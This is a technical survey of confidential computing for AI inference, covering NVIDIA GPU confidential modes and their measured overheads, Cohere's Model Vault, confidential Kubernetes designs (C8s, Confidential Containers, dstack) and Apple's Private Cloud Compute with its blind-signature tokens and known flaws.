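Hopper cannot encrypt NVLink. Its eight-GPU mode gives all eight GPUs in a server to a single CVM, so no other customer shares the links, but the traffic on them is plaintext. Blackwell encrypts NVLink for up to eight GPUs in one CVM. Blackwell can also replace the bounce buffer with encryption built into the PCIe connection if the CPU and firmware support it, though in 2025 NVIDIA still described this as a future option.

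The current generation, Rubin, extends the protected area from one server to a whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 combines 72 GPUs with 36 CPUs, and NVIDIA lists it as in full production. VentureBeat reported that the system encrypts the connections across the rack, including NVLink. Each GPU has twice the NVLink bandwidth of its Blackwell predecessor, so the system has more traffic to encrypt. The performance studies below cover only Hopper and Blackwell.

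NVIDIA has also started to offer the technology on whole rented machines. Confidential Bare Metal, announced on 21 October 2026, lets frontier model developers run their models on dedicated servers owned by cloud companies or other businesses, according to a Chinese news report, 界面新闻's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). The model owner does not control the hardware in this situation, which the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design addresses.

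Traffic between servers is still slow in confidential mode. Large services often let network cards read GPU memory directly, but Blackwell's confidential mode blocks this, so data has to pass through the CPU at each end. Chrapek and colleagues cite a measurement of about 3 GB per second between confidential H100 machines, compared with 40 GB per second between ordinary ones. Some operators split a model service between one group of machines that processes prompts and another that generates answers. Confidential mode makes this design harder to use because it depends on fast transfers between the groups.

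### Two studies of the H100

Chrapek and colleagues rented matching confidential and ordinary machines from Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with one H100 and an AMD processor. They ran Llama2 7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using the serving program vLLM. Confidential mode reduced throughput, the number of tokens produced per second, by 4.4% to 7.5%. The loss shrank as prompts grew longer and as the GPU processed more requests together in a batch.

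The study also compared the H100 with protected Intel CPUs without a GPU. The GPU cost up to twice as much per token for small batches, and the costs were about equal at a batch size of 128. The result applies to a small model that leaves most of an H100 idle. Intel supplied hardware for the study.

Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), of Mozilla's Anonym, found a larger loss in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. They used one H100 on Google's cloud with an Intel processor. In their first test they sent requests at a fixed rate, 10 a second to Mistral-7B and 5 a second to the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B. Confidential mode increased the average wait for the first token by 21.8% for Mistral and 27.8% for Qwen. It reduced throughput by 15.0% and 17.5%, measured as a share of normal throughput, as in the other studies. The paper reports these gaps as 17.7% and 21.1% because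 it divides by the confidential figure.

The waiting times probably reflect queueing more than encryption. In the second test, Mistral completed only about 1.5 requests a second even at the heaviest load, so requests arriving at 10 a second must have piled up. The average wait for a first token was 280 seconds on the ordinary machine and 341 on the confidential one. A service with spare capacity would have shorter waits, and the percentage increase on the confidential machine could be quite different.

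In the second test, which is more useful for planning, Wang and colleagues kept a fixed number of requests in progress, starting a new one whenever one finished. Qwen on the confidential machine reached its limit of 0.84 requests a second at 32 simultaneous requests. The ordinary machine handled 0.97 at that level and peaked at 1.01 with 40 simultaneous requests. At 32 requests, the median wait for a first token was 20.8 seconds with protection and 2.9 without, because only the confidential machine was full. At 40 and 50 requests, with both machines near their limits, the difference was 9.7%. An operator who measured only a lightly loaded machine could therefore buy too few GPUs. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15 to 25% more capacity to begin with.

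They did not measure where the time went, so their results don't show why the loss was more than twice what the ETH Zurich group found on the same kind of GPU. They also ran with Secure Boot off, so the machine was not fully secured.

### What tuning changed on Blackwell

Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) traced the slowdown to its causes in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, which sells confidential-computing services and benefits if the slowdown looks small, but their method was careful. They ran each test with protection on and off on one server with eight B200 GPUs and an Intel processor, using the same disks and models.

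Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1 to 3% with well-tuned software and by 30 to 40% with standard software. Much of the difference came from how the serving program SGLang handles new tokens. It normally copies each one back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next step. In confidential mode, everything else has to wait for that copy, so the GPU sits idle between steps. With 64 simultaneous requests, the throughput of the model Qwen3-8B fell 39%, from 11,137 tokens a second to 6,805. Moving the copy to a separate worker, along with related fixes, reduced the single-GPU loss to under 1% in most tests of another model. At the time of the study, the standard releases of the serving programs did not yet include this change.

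Serving software times several versions of each calculation and uses the fastest. With the GPU's timers disabled in confidential mode, the usual timing method can return negative numbers, and the software then picks a slower version unless someone switches it to a different clock.

### A cost per command and a cost per byte

Khan and colleagues attribute the slowdown to two separate costs. The first arises each time the CPU submits work to the GPU, because the command now travels through an encrypted channel. A submission took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it, about 12 more. The GPU writes an answer in steps, producing one token for every request in the batch at each step, and a step can require well over a hundred submissions. This gives a simple rule:

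extra time per step = submissions per step × 12 microseconds

In a test with vLLM and a batch size of 8, each step took 4.51 milliseconds without protection and 6.79 with it. The difference of 2.28 milliseconds fits the rule of about 12 microseconds per submission, since vLLM makes roughly 185 submissions per step. The rule was less accurate on the study's own artificial benchmark, where 181 submissions should have added 2.2 milliseconds but added 3.7. With eight GPUs, each submission added about 31 microseconds. Khan and colleagues therefore treat 12 microseconds as a minimum.

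The slowdown shrinks when the CPU submits work to the GPU less often. It can do this with a CUDA graph, a recorded sequence of GPU operations that the CPU starts with a single command. In the artificial benchmark, recording the whole step as one graph reduced the slowdown from 141% to 4%.

Encryption also slows data transfers between GPUs. It reduced NVLink's bandwidth by 10 to 18%, and small writes from one GPU to another took about four times as long. The slowdown depends on how much data the GPUs exchange.

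To illustrate how the two change as the batch grows, suppose a step needs 100 submissions and encryption makes transfers between GPUs take 10% longer. With 10 requests in the batch, the unprotected step takes 10 milliseconds, including 1 millisecond for transfers. With 100 requests, it takes 40 milliseconds, including 10 milliseconds for transfers, because ten times as many requests produce ten times as much data.

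| | 10 requests | 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Step without protection | 10 ms | 40 ms |
| Added by submissions | 100 × 0.012 = 1.2 ms (12%) | 1.2 ms (3%) |
| Added by encrypted transfers | 10% of 1 ms = 0.1 ms (1%) | 10% of 10 ms = 1 ms (2.5%) |
| Submission cost per token | 0.12 ms | 0.012 ms |
| Transfer cost per token | 0.01 ms | 0.01 ms |

The larger batch spreads the same 1.2 milliseconds over ten times as many tokens. It doesn't reduce the transfer overhead per token, because each additional token adds data to encrypt. That overhead becomes a larger share of the step here because transfers take up more of the time.

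Khan and colleagues removed most of the submission overhead, then ran MiniMax-M2.7, a model with 229 billion parameters, on all eight GPUs. They found no measurable performance loss with 1 to 8 simultaneous requests, and a loss of about 5% with 64 or 128.

The kind of request matters more. The GPUs exchange data about all of a prompt's tokens at once when they read it, but only a little data at each step when they write the answer. For 1,024-token prompts, the loss was 14.4% with 256-token answers and 1.1% with 2,048-token answers. The 1.1% came from a single run, and repeated runs gave about 3%, the figure Khan and colleagues use. Dividing the model among four GPUs instead of eight halved the loss to 1.5% and kept 94% of the throughput.

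The headline performance loss of 1 to 3% applies to long answers on tuned software. A service that reads long documents and returns a one-word classification would probably lose more. Training lost 10 to 13% in two of the three configurations tested. In the third, which used 8-bit numbers, each step took 24% longer.

NVIDIA's own results fall in between. It tested Qwen3.5-397B on the B300, a newer Blackwell chip, and advertised up to 98% of normal performance, but its measurements include losses of up to 7.5%.

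| Study | Hardware | Models | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD CPU | Llama2 7B | 4.4 to 7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel CPU | Mistral-7B, Qwen3-30B-A3B | About 10 to 17% |
| Khan and colleagues, tuned | One to eight B200s, Intel CPU | Qwen2.5-72B, MiniMax-M2.7 | About 0 to 3% in the main tests |
| Khan and colleagues, standard software | One B200, Intel CPU | Qwen3-8B | 34 to 39% |
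| NVIDIA | B300s, Intel CPU | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0 to 7.5% |

Overhead varies more within the B200 study than between the two GPU generations, which suggests that software and workload affect it more than the chip does. Both H100 studies used a single GPU, so they do not measure the overhead of protecting a model split across several.

Loading the weights is also slower. In the B200 tests, the encrypted path from CPU to GPU carried 3.5 to 10 GB per second, depending on the test, compared with 51.6 GB per second without encryption. At those rates, 100 GB of weights would take 10 to 29 seconds to load instead of 2. The delay matters little if a service loads its model once, but more if it swaps models frequently.

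### Cohere's Model Vault

Cohere launched Model Vault Encrypted, its confidential inference service, on 16 September 2026. Model Vault already gave each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. The Encrypted version pairs the CVM with a GPU in confidential mode, so Cohere's promise to hide prompts and answers from itself and the cloud provider covers both the CPU and the GPU. Cohere charged nothing extra for it at launch (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere acknowledges in *Frequently Asked Questions About Model Vault Encrypted* that it and its infrastructure can still see which model a customer calls and the timing and size of each request.

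The customer runs a small program, the proxy, on its own machines. Before sending a prompt, the proxy obtains a public key from the vault along with attestation evidence for both the CPU and the GPU. It checks that:

- the hardware is genuine and its debugging functions are off;
- the measurements of the firmware, operating system, serving software and GPU match a policy that Cohere has published;
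- the public key belongs to the attested CVM.

If any check fails, the proxy refuses to connect. Otherwise it encrypts the prompt with that key, so the load balancer in front of the vault cannot read it.

Kerner wrote that it was not entirely clear whether verification happens once at start-up or on every request. According to Cohere's *Remote Attestation*, the frequency is between the two and depends on the processor. On AMD machines, the proxy sends a new random challenge each time it fetches the public key, and the vault must reply with new evidence. On Intel machines, an Intel service checks the vault and issues a signed token that is valid for a few minutes. The proxy checks this token at the start of each session but sends no challenge of its own. Every answer also comes with an attestation certificate, which the customer can check and keep.

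Cohere says the result reflects the vault's current state. The signature does, but most of the measurements date from start-up, so they would not reveal an attacker who took over the serving software later. Checking more often mainly protects against a replaced machine or an expired approval.

Some of the checks are also weaker than they look. The Model Vault app displays a green shield, but Cohere's *Verifying Your Deployment* warns that nothing ties the shield to the customer's actual connection. On Intel machines, outdated processor firmware triggers a warning but does not block the connection, so a customer with sensitive data has to read the security notices. On both kinds of machine, NVIDIA's own service checks the GPU's evidence, so the customer has to trust the manufacturer's assessment of its own product.

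Kerner reported that Cohere planned to publish the full serving software so that auditors could confirm it does not log or leak data. Cohere's documentation describes the code as already open and reproducibly built. Some firmware from the hardware makers and the cloud platform remains closed. Attestation can confirm the version of that firmware, but Cohere concedes that customers cannot audit it.

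## C8s: running AI microservices under an untrusted cluster manager

Cohere's vault is a single service, but many AI products consist of several programs on several machines. Operators usually run each program in its own container, which the operating system isolates from the others. Kubernetes is the dominant software for running large numbers of containers. It joins machines, or nodes, into a cluster and groups closely related containers into pods. A control plane assigns each pod to a node and keeps the cluster's records, and an agent on each node, the kubelet, makes sure the containers run, according to Kubernetes' documentation.

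### What the control plane can reach

Running every node as a CVM prevents the hypervisor from reading its memory, but nodes still execute the control plane's instructions. Whoever controls the control plane can make a node start a second container next to the model and copy data from there, or use the standard command `kubectl exec` to run a program inside a container that is already running. Both programs run inside the CVM, where the data is unencrypted. A Confidential Computing Consortium article describes this as the control plane having "remote code execution" inside an otherwise isolated machine. Cloud companies often run the control plane for their customers, which gives them a way to access the data that customers rented confidential nodes to protect from them.

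The control plane also distributes passwords and keys, which Kubernetes stores in objects called Secrets. These are unencrypted by default. Operators can turn encryption on, but according to Kubernetes' security guidance, anyone allowed to create a pod that uses a Secret can also see its value. Add-on tools for encrypting Secrets do not protect them from a hostile control plane either, because its central server handles the plaintext.

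Encrypting the traffic between services does not protect them from an untrusted cluster manager. In mutual TLS, both ends of a connection present a certificate. Istio, a common tool for adding mutual TLS to a cluster, normally gives a pod its certificate in exchange for a token from Kubernetes. The certificate shows that Kubernetes runs the pod under a certain name, such as "retrieval", but not what code the pod runs. An attacker who controls the Kubernetes control plane can therefore start a different program under that name and get a valid certificate for it. According to Istio's *Security Model*, someone who takes over the Kubernetes central server has effectively taken over the whole cluster and all its encrypted connections.

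### One question, four services

For example, an employee might ask a company's document assistant what a supplier's contract says about late delivery. The gateway receives the question and checks the employee's account. Retrieval searches the document library and picks the five most relevant passages. Inference passes the question and passages to a language model, which drafts an answer. An output filter then removes anything the employee should not see, such as bank details, and returns the answer through the gateway.

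Each service must read the text it works on. The table lists who else can read it under ordinary Kubernetes, Kubernetes with confidential nodes, and C8s, a design for confidential clusters. "Host" means whoever controls the software the nodes run on.

| Hop | Text | Plain Kubernetes | Confidential nodes alone | C8s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to gateway | Question | Host, control plane | Control plane; also the host if TLS ends outside the CVM | Nobody |
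| Gateway to retrieval | Question | Host, control plane, network operator | Control plane, network operator | Nobody |
| Retrieval to inference | Question and passages | Host, control plane, network operator | Control plane, network operator | Nobody |
| Inference to filter | Draft answer | Host, control plane, network operator | Control plane, network operator | Nobody |
| Filter to gateway | Final answer | Host, control plane, network operator | Control plane, network operator | Nobody |
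| Gateway to employee | Final answer | Host, control plane | Control plane; also the host if TLS starts outside the CVM | Nobody |

The table includes the network operator because traffic between pods is plaintext by default. Mutual TLS would remove the network operator from the table, but the control plane would remain. The exception in the employee's rows covers a mistake that is easy to make. Clusters often decrypt incoming traffic at a router in front of the pods. The hosting company kvant warns in *Who verifies the verifier?* (2026) that this exposes the plaintext on an untrusted machine even when the pod behind it is confidential.

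The retrieval service also needs access to the document library. Under C8s, outside storage holds only encrypted files, which the retrieval service decrypts in its own protected memory. An ordinary hosted search database would not work, because it needs both the question and the documents unencrypted to compare them. The operator would have to run the database inside the protected area as well.

### How C8s takes decisions away from the control plane

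*C8s* (Asad, McClurg and Andrade, April 2026) describes an architecture but does not test its speed. All three work for Confidential.ai, the company behind the B200 measurements. In their design, the control plane still schedules pods, restarts them and handles service discovery, but attested components control which programs may run and which may join the network.

In the version that is easiest to explain, each node is a CVM. An enforcer on the node intercepts every request to start a container and checks the hash of the container's image, the packaged file from which it starts, against a signed list of approved images. If the hash is not on the list, the container does not start. The node has its own copy of the list, so it does not have to query the control plane.

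By default, though, C8s gives every pod its own CVM. The pod downloads its container image after start-up, so the hardware does not measure it. Instead, measured software inside the CVM checks the image, as in the confidential containers that Guo and colleagues prefer. The pod can carry a list of permitted image hashes, which is strict but forces the operator to rebuild the pod's configuration whenever the list changes. Or it can carry the customer's public key and accept any image that the customer has signed.

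Signing is the default on platforms with many customers because it is easier to operate, but it shows a verifier only that the customer approved the program, not which program it is. Unless the customer can withdraw a signature, the control plane could start an old version with a known flaw.

#### The identity service

The Certificate Distribution Service (CDS) gives approved pods identities based on evidence about their code instead of their Kubernetes names. Each pod attests to the CDS and, as in RA-TLS, includes a hash of its new public key in the attestation report. If the report passes, the CDS signs a certificate for that key, valid for a matter of hours.

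A pod has to repeat the process to renew its certificate. If engineers find a flaw in a program and remove the program from the approved list, its pods lose access when their certificates expire. This makes a separate system for cancelling certificates unnecessary, but the flawed program may stay connected for several hours.

The CDS also performs attestation-gated key release, as in the Pattern Labs and Anthropic design. In the recommended arrangement, the customer's key service checks the pod's report and encrypts the key for that pod, so the CDS only forwards ciphertext. Many cloud key services cannot encrypt for an outside public key, so the fallback for them passes the plaintext key through the CDS's memory.

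Someone who stole the CDS's signing key could give any program a valid identity, but could not decrypt earlier traffic. The CDS runs in its own CVM, and the operator has to attest it by hand when installing the cluster, because nothing else in the cluster is trusted yet.

The operator's power to sign the list of approved images is harder to contain. Asad and colleagues count operators among the untrusted parties, yet an operator could approve a version of the gateway that records every question. To expose this, the CDS publishes the list it is enforcing and the previous one. But an operator could approve the recording gateway, use it for a day and then update the list twice, after which neither published list would show it. Asad and colleagues plan a complete, tamper-evident history but have not built it into the design.

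#### The encrypted mesh

A proxy intercepts the traffic between pods and wraps it in RA-TLS, so the programs need no changes. Each side only checks the CDS's signature on the other's certificate, because the CDS has already examined the other's attestation report. In the original RA-TLS, the two sides examined each other's reports themselves.

If the control plane adds its own machine to the list of retrieval servers, the gateway's connection to that machine fails before the gateway sends the question, because the machine has no certificate from the CDS. The weakness that Gu and colleagues found in RA-TLS remains, but an attacker who extracted a pod's reusable key could impersonate the pod only until the certificate expired.

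The employee's software also has to verify the gateway. The CDS signs the current time, and the gateway gets a new attestation report containing that signature, so any user can see that the report is no older than the signed time, typically a few minutes earlier. Sending a random challenge for each verification would not work at scale because the hardware produces signed reports too slowly. A user who does not want the gateway to read the question can encrypt it directly for the pods behind the gateway. This adds about 64 bytes per possible recipient, or 6.4 KB for a pool of 100 pods.

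### What C8s leaves open

Asad and colleagues conclude that a hostile control plane can only deny service, for example by stopping pods or refusing to schedule them. Their threat model excludes side channels, bugs in approved programs, customers who copy a model by querying it repeatedly, and physical attacks. Excluding physical attacks means the design trusts the cloud company not to tamper with the circuit boards, even though it distrusts the same company as operator of the hypervisor.

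TLS hides what the employee asks but not when or how often the employee connects. For sensitive uses, C8s supports a relay based on the Oblivious HTTP standard. The relay can read the employee's network address but cannot decrypt the request, while the gateway receives the request from the relay's address. This works only if the relay and gateway do not share their records.

The claim about denial of service looks too strong for the node-level version. The paper's table of control-plane attacks covers malicious extra containers, leaked Secrets, false nodes and intercepted traffic. It does not cover `kubectl exec` or changes to a program's start-up options, and checking an image's hash stops neither. If the approved inference image includes a shell, the control plane could use it to print the employee's question. The "Nobody" entry in the table above is therefore correct only if something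 else blocks such commands.

### Confidential Containers: one small CVM for each pod

Confidential Containers does block them, if the owner configures it properly. Red Hat, Intel, IBM and others started this open-source project in 2021, and the Cloud Native Computing Foundation accepted it as an incubating project in July 2026 (CNCF, 2026). It runs each pod in its own small CVM using Kata Containers, an older project that C8s also builds on.

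Confidential Containers' *Design Overview* explains the choice of the pod as a compromise between isolating the whole node and isolating each container. A boundary around the node would include the kubelet and other cluster software, giving an attacker more code to exploit. If each container had its own boundary, containers in the same pod would have to send their shared traffic outside the boundary.

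The host still has to communicate with the CVM, if only to start the containers. It sends requests to the Kata agent, a program in the CVM that checks each one against a policy. The policy can allow only images with certain hashes and refuse `kubectl exec`. The attestation evidence includes a hash of the policy, as Confidential Containers' *Init-Data* explains, so a verifier can tell whether someone has changed the policy.

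kvant, which offers AI services on this technology, describes how an administrator with full control of the cluster would fare. The agent refuses the administrator's `exec` command. The administrator edits the policy to allow it, but now the policy's hash is different, and the key service withholds the pod's secrets. Next the administrator substitutes a modified image, and the CVM rejects it because it lacks the right signature. This is a thought experiment, not a test, but it shows why the policy and the keys have to depend on the same attestation.

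It also assumes a strict policy. Red Hat's *Deploying confidential containers on Azure* warns customers not to use the permissive default policy in production. Attestation reports can also mislead verifiers because, by default, pods with different images, even from different companies, can produce interchangeable reports if their owners have enabled direct requests for evidence. Confidential Containers' *Features* calls this an "evidence factory" and recommends adding something unique to each owner's measured configuration.

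NVIDIA notes in *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* that traffic between applications is outside the project's scope, so the assistant's four services would have to set up their own encrypted connections. Contrast, a product from Edgeless Systems, adds these connections. It issues certificates only to pods whose policy appears on an approved list, and the policy fixes the program's command and arguments as well as the container image.

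According to Edgeless Systems' *Policies*, these checks don't prevent the host from starting a pod's containers in any order or leaving one out. If the operator puts the assistant's output filter in the same pod as the model, the host could start the model without the filter, so the operator has to make sure that answers can leave the pod only through the filter. If the filter runs in a separate pod with its own certificate, the gateway can accept answers only from the filter.

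### dstack: many pods in one CVM

Giving each pod its own CVM uses memory. In June 2026, Yang, Wang and colleagues proposed that many pods could share a CVM and still prove their identities separately (*Implement Kubernetes Pod-Level Remote Attestation for Confidential Workloads on dstack*). The team works at the phone maker OPPO and at Phala, which develops confidential-computing software.

Intel TDX's measurement registers do not suit this purpose because software can only extend them. Pods start and stop constantly, so a verifier would need the node's full history to interpret the final value. dstack uses the registers only for the node's own software. During setup, the node admits system programs with special privileges. It then triggers an irreversible "privilege fuse", after which it rejects any new pod that asks for such privileges and the register's value no longer changes.

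A pod's identity goes into the attestation report through the 64-byte field that normally carries the verifier's challenge. When a pod requests a report, an agent on the node gets the calling pod's identity from the operating system's kernel, so a pod cannot impersonate another. The agent then hashes together the verifier's data, the pod's identifier and a hash of its complete specification, including images, commands and environment variables. The processor signs the result along with the registers. A verifier who knows the expected specification can recompute the hash and compare it with the one in the report.

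In a test on a machine with 64 GB of memory, the shared software took 793 MB and each idle pod added about 2 MB, while Confidential Containers needed about 2,075 MB for each pod. The four-service assistant would therefore need roughly 0.8 GB with the shared software and 8.3 GB with Confidential Containers. The saving matters on a node with dozens of small services but is minor next to the memory of a large model. Asad and colleagues put the usual overhead of a pod-level CVM at a few hundred megabytes, so the 2,075 MB figure may partly reflect the memory each CVM was given rather than the memory it needed. Start-up times were closer, at 6.25 seconds for dstack and 8.85 for Confidential Containers.

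Yang and colleagues also argue that Confidential Containers proves only that a trusted operating system is running, without identifying the container. This is true of the default configuration, but a strict policy does identify the image if it pins the image hash and the attestation report includes the policy's own hash.

| | C8s | Confidential Containers | dstack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation unit | One CVM per pod by default, or one per node | One CVM per pod | One CVM shared by many pods |
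| Trusted software besides the application | Guest operating system, pod or node agents, and the CDS | Small guest operating system, Kata agent and the key service | Full node operating system, kubelet, node agent and key service |
| What a verifier learns | The CVM runs known software that admits only approved images | The guest software and the policy; the image too, if the policy pins it | The node's software and the pod's complete specification |

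dstack gives the verifier the most detail by default but has the largest amount of software to trust. If an attacker breaks out of one pod and takes over the shared kernel, the attacker can reach the others. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the larger area of damage and add several barriers, including separate storage keys and a ban on `kubectl exec` unless the pod's owner permits it. They have not yet added GPUs, so dstack could protect the assistant's gateway and retrieval service but not a model that runs on a GPU.

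GPUs also affect the choice between pod-level and node-level boundaries in C8s. NVIDIA's confidential mode ties a GPU to a single CVM, so a pod-level boundary gives each pod a whole GPU or a fixed partition of one. With a node-level boundary, several pods can share the GPU, but they are less isolated from each other.

### When splitting a service limits a leak

Suppose the document library holds 10,000 passages, employees ask 200 questions a day, and an attacker exploits a bug in the inference service. Attestation still looks normal because the approved program is running. The attacker gets the weights, the questions and five passages per question, or at most 1,000 passages a day. They cannot request the rest of the library because only the retrieval service has the key, and it accepts requests only from the gateway. An attacker who took over the output filter instead would see the answers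 but not the weights or the library.

If retrieval accepts requests from any approved service, the attacker can send searches from inference and collect the whole library with as few as 2,000 of them. Asad and colleagues describe a mesh in which a valid CDS certificate is enough to connect, so an operator would need additional rules about which service may call which. Google's Private AI Compute, which is already deployed, has services check one another in a chain.

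Splitting the application into services mainly protects secrets that only one service needs, such as the weights and the library. It protects the user's question less, because the gateway, retrieval and inference services all have to read it, and a bug in any of them could expose it.

Even that benefit disappears if the services share credentials. In Istio, an attacker who takes over a pod may be able to steal its service account token. If all four services use the same account, the attacker can pose as any of them. Attackers exploited shared credentials at Fireworks AI in October 2026. C8s avoids this problem for decryption keys by tying each key to a particular program, so two companies' models can run on one node without either receiving the other's key. But in its node-level version, a single proxy normally holds the certificates of every pod on the node, and an attacker who takes over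 the proxy gets them all.

Logs can undo the separation without any attack on the services. Clusters often collect log messages from every container in a central store. If inference logs its prompts for debugging and the filter logs the text it removes, a thief with access to the store gets both the prompts and the details the filter was meant to hold back. *Confidential Containers Self-assessment* (Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum, 2024) leaves it to the owners of each application to decide where its logs go. A strict policy can stop the host from reading a container's output, but it cannot stop an approved program from sending its logs elsewhere.

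Shared storage has the same effect. If retrieval keeps the library in a volume that inference can also decrypt, perhaps because both use it for temporary files, an attacker who controls inference can read the library without sending any searches. dstack gives each workload a separate storage key on each node, but an attacker who took over the kernel could still read the files while a pod was using them.

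## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: from Apple's servers to Google's

Apple left general-purpose logging out of its AI servers to prevent data from leaking through logs. Its Private Cloud Compute (PCC) handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the model on a user's iPhone, iPad or Mac. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, who reverse-engineered the software that connects Apple's devices to PCC, report in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (2026) that the service has hundreds of millions of users.

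### Five requirements

*Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's June 2024 post introducing the system, sets five requirements for it. The original servers, or nodes, run a cut-down version of Apple's operating systems on Apple's own chips instead of using confidential virtual machines (CVMs).

Stateless computation means that a node uses personal data only to answer the request and keeps nothing afterwards. The inference program deletes the data when it finishes, and the node periodically replaces the memory areas that handled it. In case some data still reaches the disk by mistake, the Secure Enclave, a protected part of the chip, creates a new disk encryption key at every restart and does not save the old one, so nobody can then read the leftover data.

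Apple also wanted enforceable guarantees, which depend on technical limits instead of promises about staff conduct. A node runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and it cannot load or generate new code while running. Load balancers and other supporting equipment have no keys to decrypt requests, so the guarantees do not depend on their behaviour.

The third requirement, no privileged runtime access, applies even to engineers repairing an outage. Apple left out remote shells and debugging tools, which removes the kind of access that `kubectl exec` gives a cluster's administrator. Only logs and metrics in a fixed, audited format can leave the node.

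Non-targetability means an attacker cannot target a specific user without attempting a broad compromise of the system. Apple assumes a skilled attacker with physical access might break into a few nodes. It tries to make this rare by photographing the components in high resolution before sealing each server, fitting a tamper switch, and inspecting the server again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. It also hides who sent each request and spreads requests over many nodes to make a compromised node less useful to an attacker.

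The last requirement, verifiable transparency, is that outside researchers can inspect the software and confirm that the production nodes run it. Apple publishes the measurement of every release in a transparency log, a public record that it can add to but can't remove entries from without detection. Such logs typically hash the entries together, so changing or removing one alters the final value. The operator could still show one user a different log from everyone else's, so outsiders need to compare copies.

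### From the phone to the server and back

Suppose someone asks an iPhone to summarise a long email. In the versions that Dittmar and colleagues tested, this task always used PCC, and users had no setting to keep it on the device. Combining their account with Apple's, the request goes like this:

1. The phone identifies itself to Apple's Identity Service, which confirms that it may use PCC and signs a long-lived credential without seeing it.
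2. The phone presents this credential to another Apple service through a relay and receives a batch of one-time tokens.
3. A load balancer suggests a small set of nodes that are likely to be free. It does not know who is asking.
4. The phone checks each node's certificate and attestation, and looks for the node's measurement in the transparency log. If the measurement is absent, the phone will not encrypt the request for that node.
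5. The phone encrypts the email and the long-lived credential so that only the accepted nodes can read them. It attaches a one-time token outside the encryption and sends everything through the relay.
6. A gateway checks the one-time token. A node then decrypts the request, checks the credential and returns the summary.

A company other than Apple runs the relay, which uses the Oblivious HTTP standard, like the optional relay in C8s. The relay hides the phone's network address from Apple only as long as the two companies keep their records separate.

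| Part of the system | What it can see | What is hidden from it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity Service | The user's account and device | Requests |
| Relay | The phone's network address | The contents of the request |
| Load balancer and gateway | One-time token and routing details | Network address, account and email |
| PCC node | The email and the credentials | Network address and account |

The credentials are anonymous because Apple issues them with blind signatures, in which the signer approves a number without learning what it is. As a toy example, suppose a token is a number, and a signature on it is valid if the signature's cube leaves that number as the remainder when divided by 33. Apple's secret method of signing is to raise a number to the seventh power and keep the remainder after dividing by 33.

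The phone chooses 5 as its token and 2 as a secret blinding factor. It multiplies 5 by 2³ to get 40, divides by 33, and sends the remainder, 7, to Apple. Apple computes 7⁷, divides by 33, and sends back the remainder, 28. The phone divides 28 by its blinding factor of 2 to get 14. This is a valid signature on 5 because 14³ is 2,744, which leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33.

Apple signed the number 7 and later sees the token 5 with the signature 14, but it cannot tell that they belong together. Suppose another phone had asked it to sign 10 on the same day. A phone with the token 5 and a blinding factor of 29 would also have sent 10, since 5 × 29³ leaves a remainder of 10, so either phone could have produced the token. In practice the numbers are hundreds of digits long, which prevents outsiders from working out the signing method.

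#### What a broken node can collect

An attacker who controls a node and the load balancer has no obvious way to direct one person's requests to that node, because no account or network address identifies whose requests they are. Suppose PCC had 1,000 nodes, each phone encrypted each request for 10 randomly chosen nodes, and an attacker controlled one node. The attacker could decrypt at most 1% of requests. Someone who sent 20 requests in a day would have an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of encrypting at least one for the attacker's node.

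Non-targetability therefore limits the damage a compromised node can do but does not eliminate it. The email may also contain the user's name, so an attacker who happened to receive it could identify the sender.

Dittmar and colleagues found that PCC checked tokens less strictly than Apple's documentation described. They could use a "one-time" token two to five times. They could also combine a token from one Mac with a credential from another, although Apple had said it verified the connection between the two. The nodes did not check the signature on the long-lived credential, even though Apple's published source code contains that check.

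These flaws mostly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service and how much. More important for privacy, each one-time token comes with an extra value that links it to the long-lived credential. A node that receives the token, the value and the credential can work out which of its requests came from the same device, though not whose device it is. Apple clarified its documentation in response but did not change the protocol or the checks.

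### Doubts from 2024 and what came of them

The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the design within days of the announcement, before Apple had released any code. Its review, *PCC*, called the design excellent in conventional security terms but raised several doubts, some of which Apple addressed later that year. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* announced a security guide, source code for some important components, and rewards of up to $1 million for finding flaws. Apple also released a Virtual Research Environment, which lets researchers run the node software on a Mac, modify it and check the transparency log's consistency.

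| Criticism in 2024 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| Researchers might not get enough code to review | Largely answered, though Apple has released source code for only part of the system |
| Nobody outside knew what the logs would contain | Largely answered, since Apple published the source code of the log filter |
| Apple might use PCC to train models, which would retain user data | Apple's stated requirements still rule this out, but attestation does not prove it |
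| A known flaw let programs on some Apple GPUs read each other's leftover data | Apple's later posts do not discuss it; the flaw did not affect NVIDIA's GPUs, which PCC uses at Google |
| Apple controls the attestation keys | Unchanged on Apple's servers; at Google, other companies' hardware also vouches for the software |
| An attacker in full control of the load balancer might fake the statistics used to audit it | Apple's later posts do not answer this directly |

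Access to the code has already helped uncover a serious flaw. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (July 2026) described the flaw, which was in the program that sets up a PCC node at start-up. A researcher at the security company found it with the Virtual Research Environment and showed that an attacker could redirect some of a node's operational data to an outside server. Apple paid $150,000 for the report. Apple had signed and measured the faulty program like any other, so a phone's checks would not have revealed the problem.

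Dittmar and colleagues note that the builds are not reproducible and that the published programs lack the labels that would make them easier to read. Apple also allows itself up to 90 days to publish a release after logging it, unless an update replaces the release sooner. A phone may therefore send data to software whose measurement is public but which outsiders cannot yet examine.

### The extension to Google Cloud

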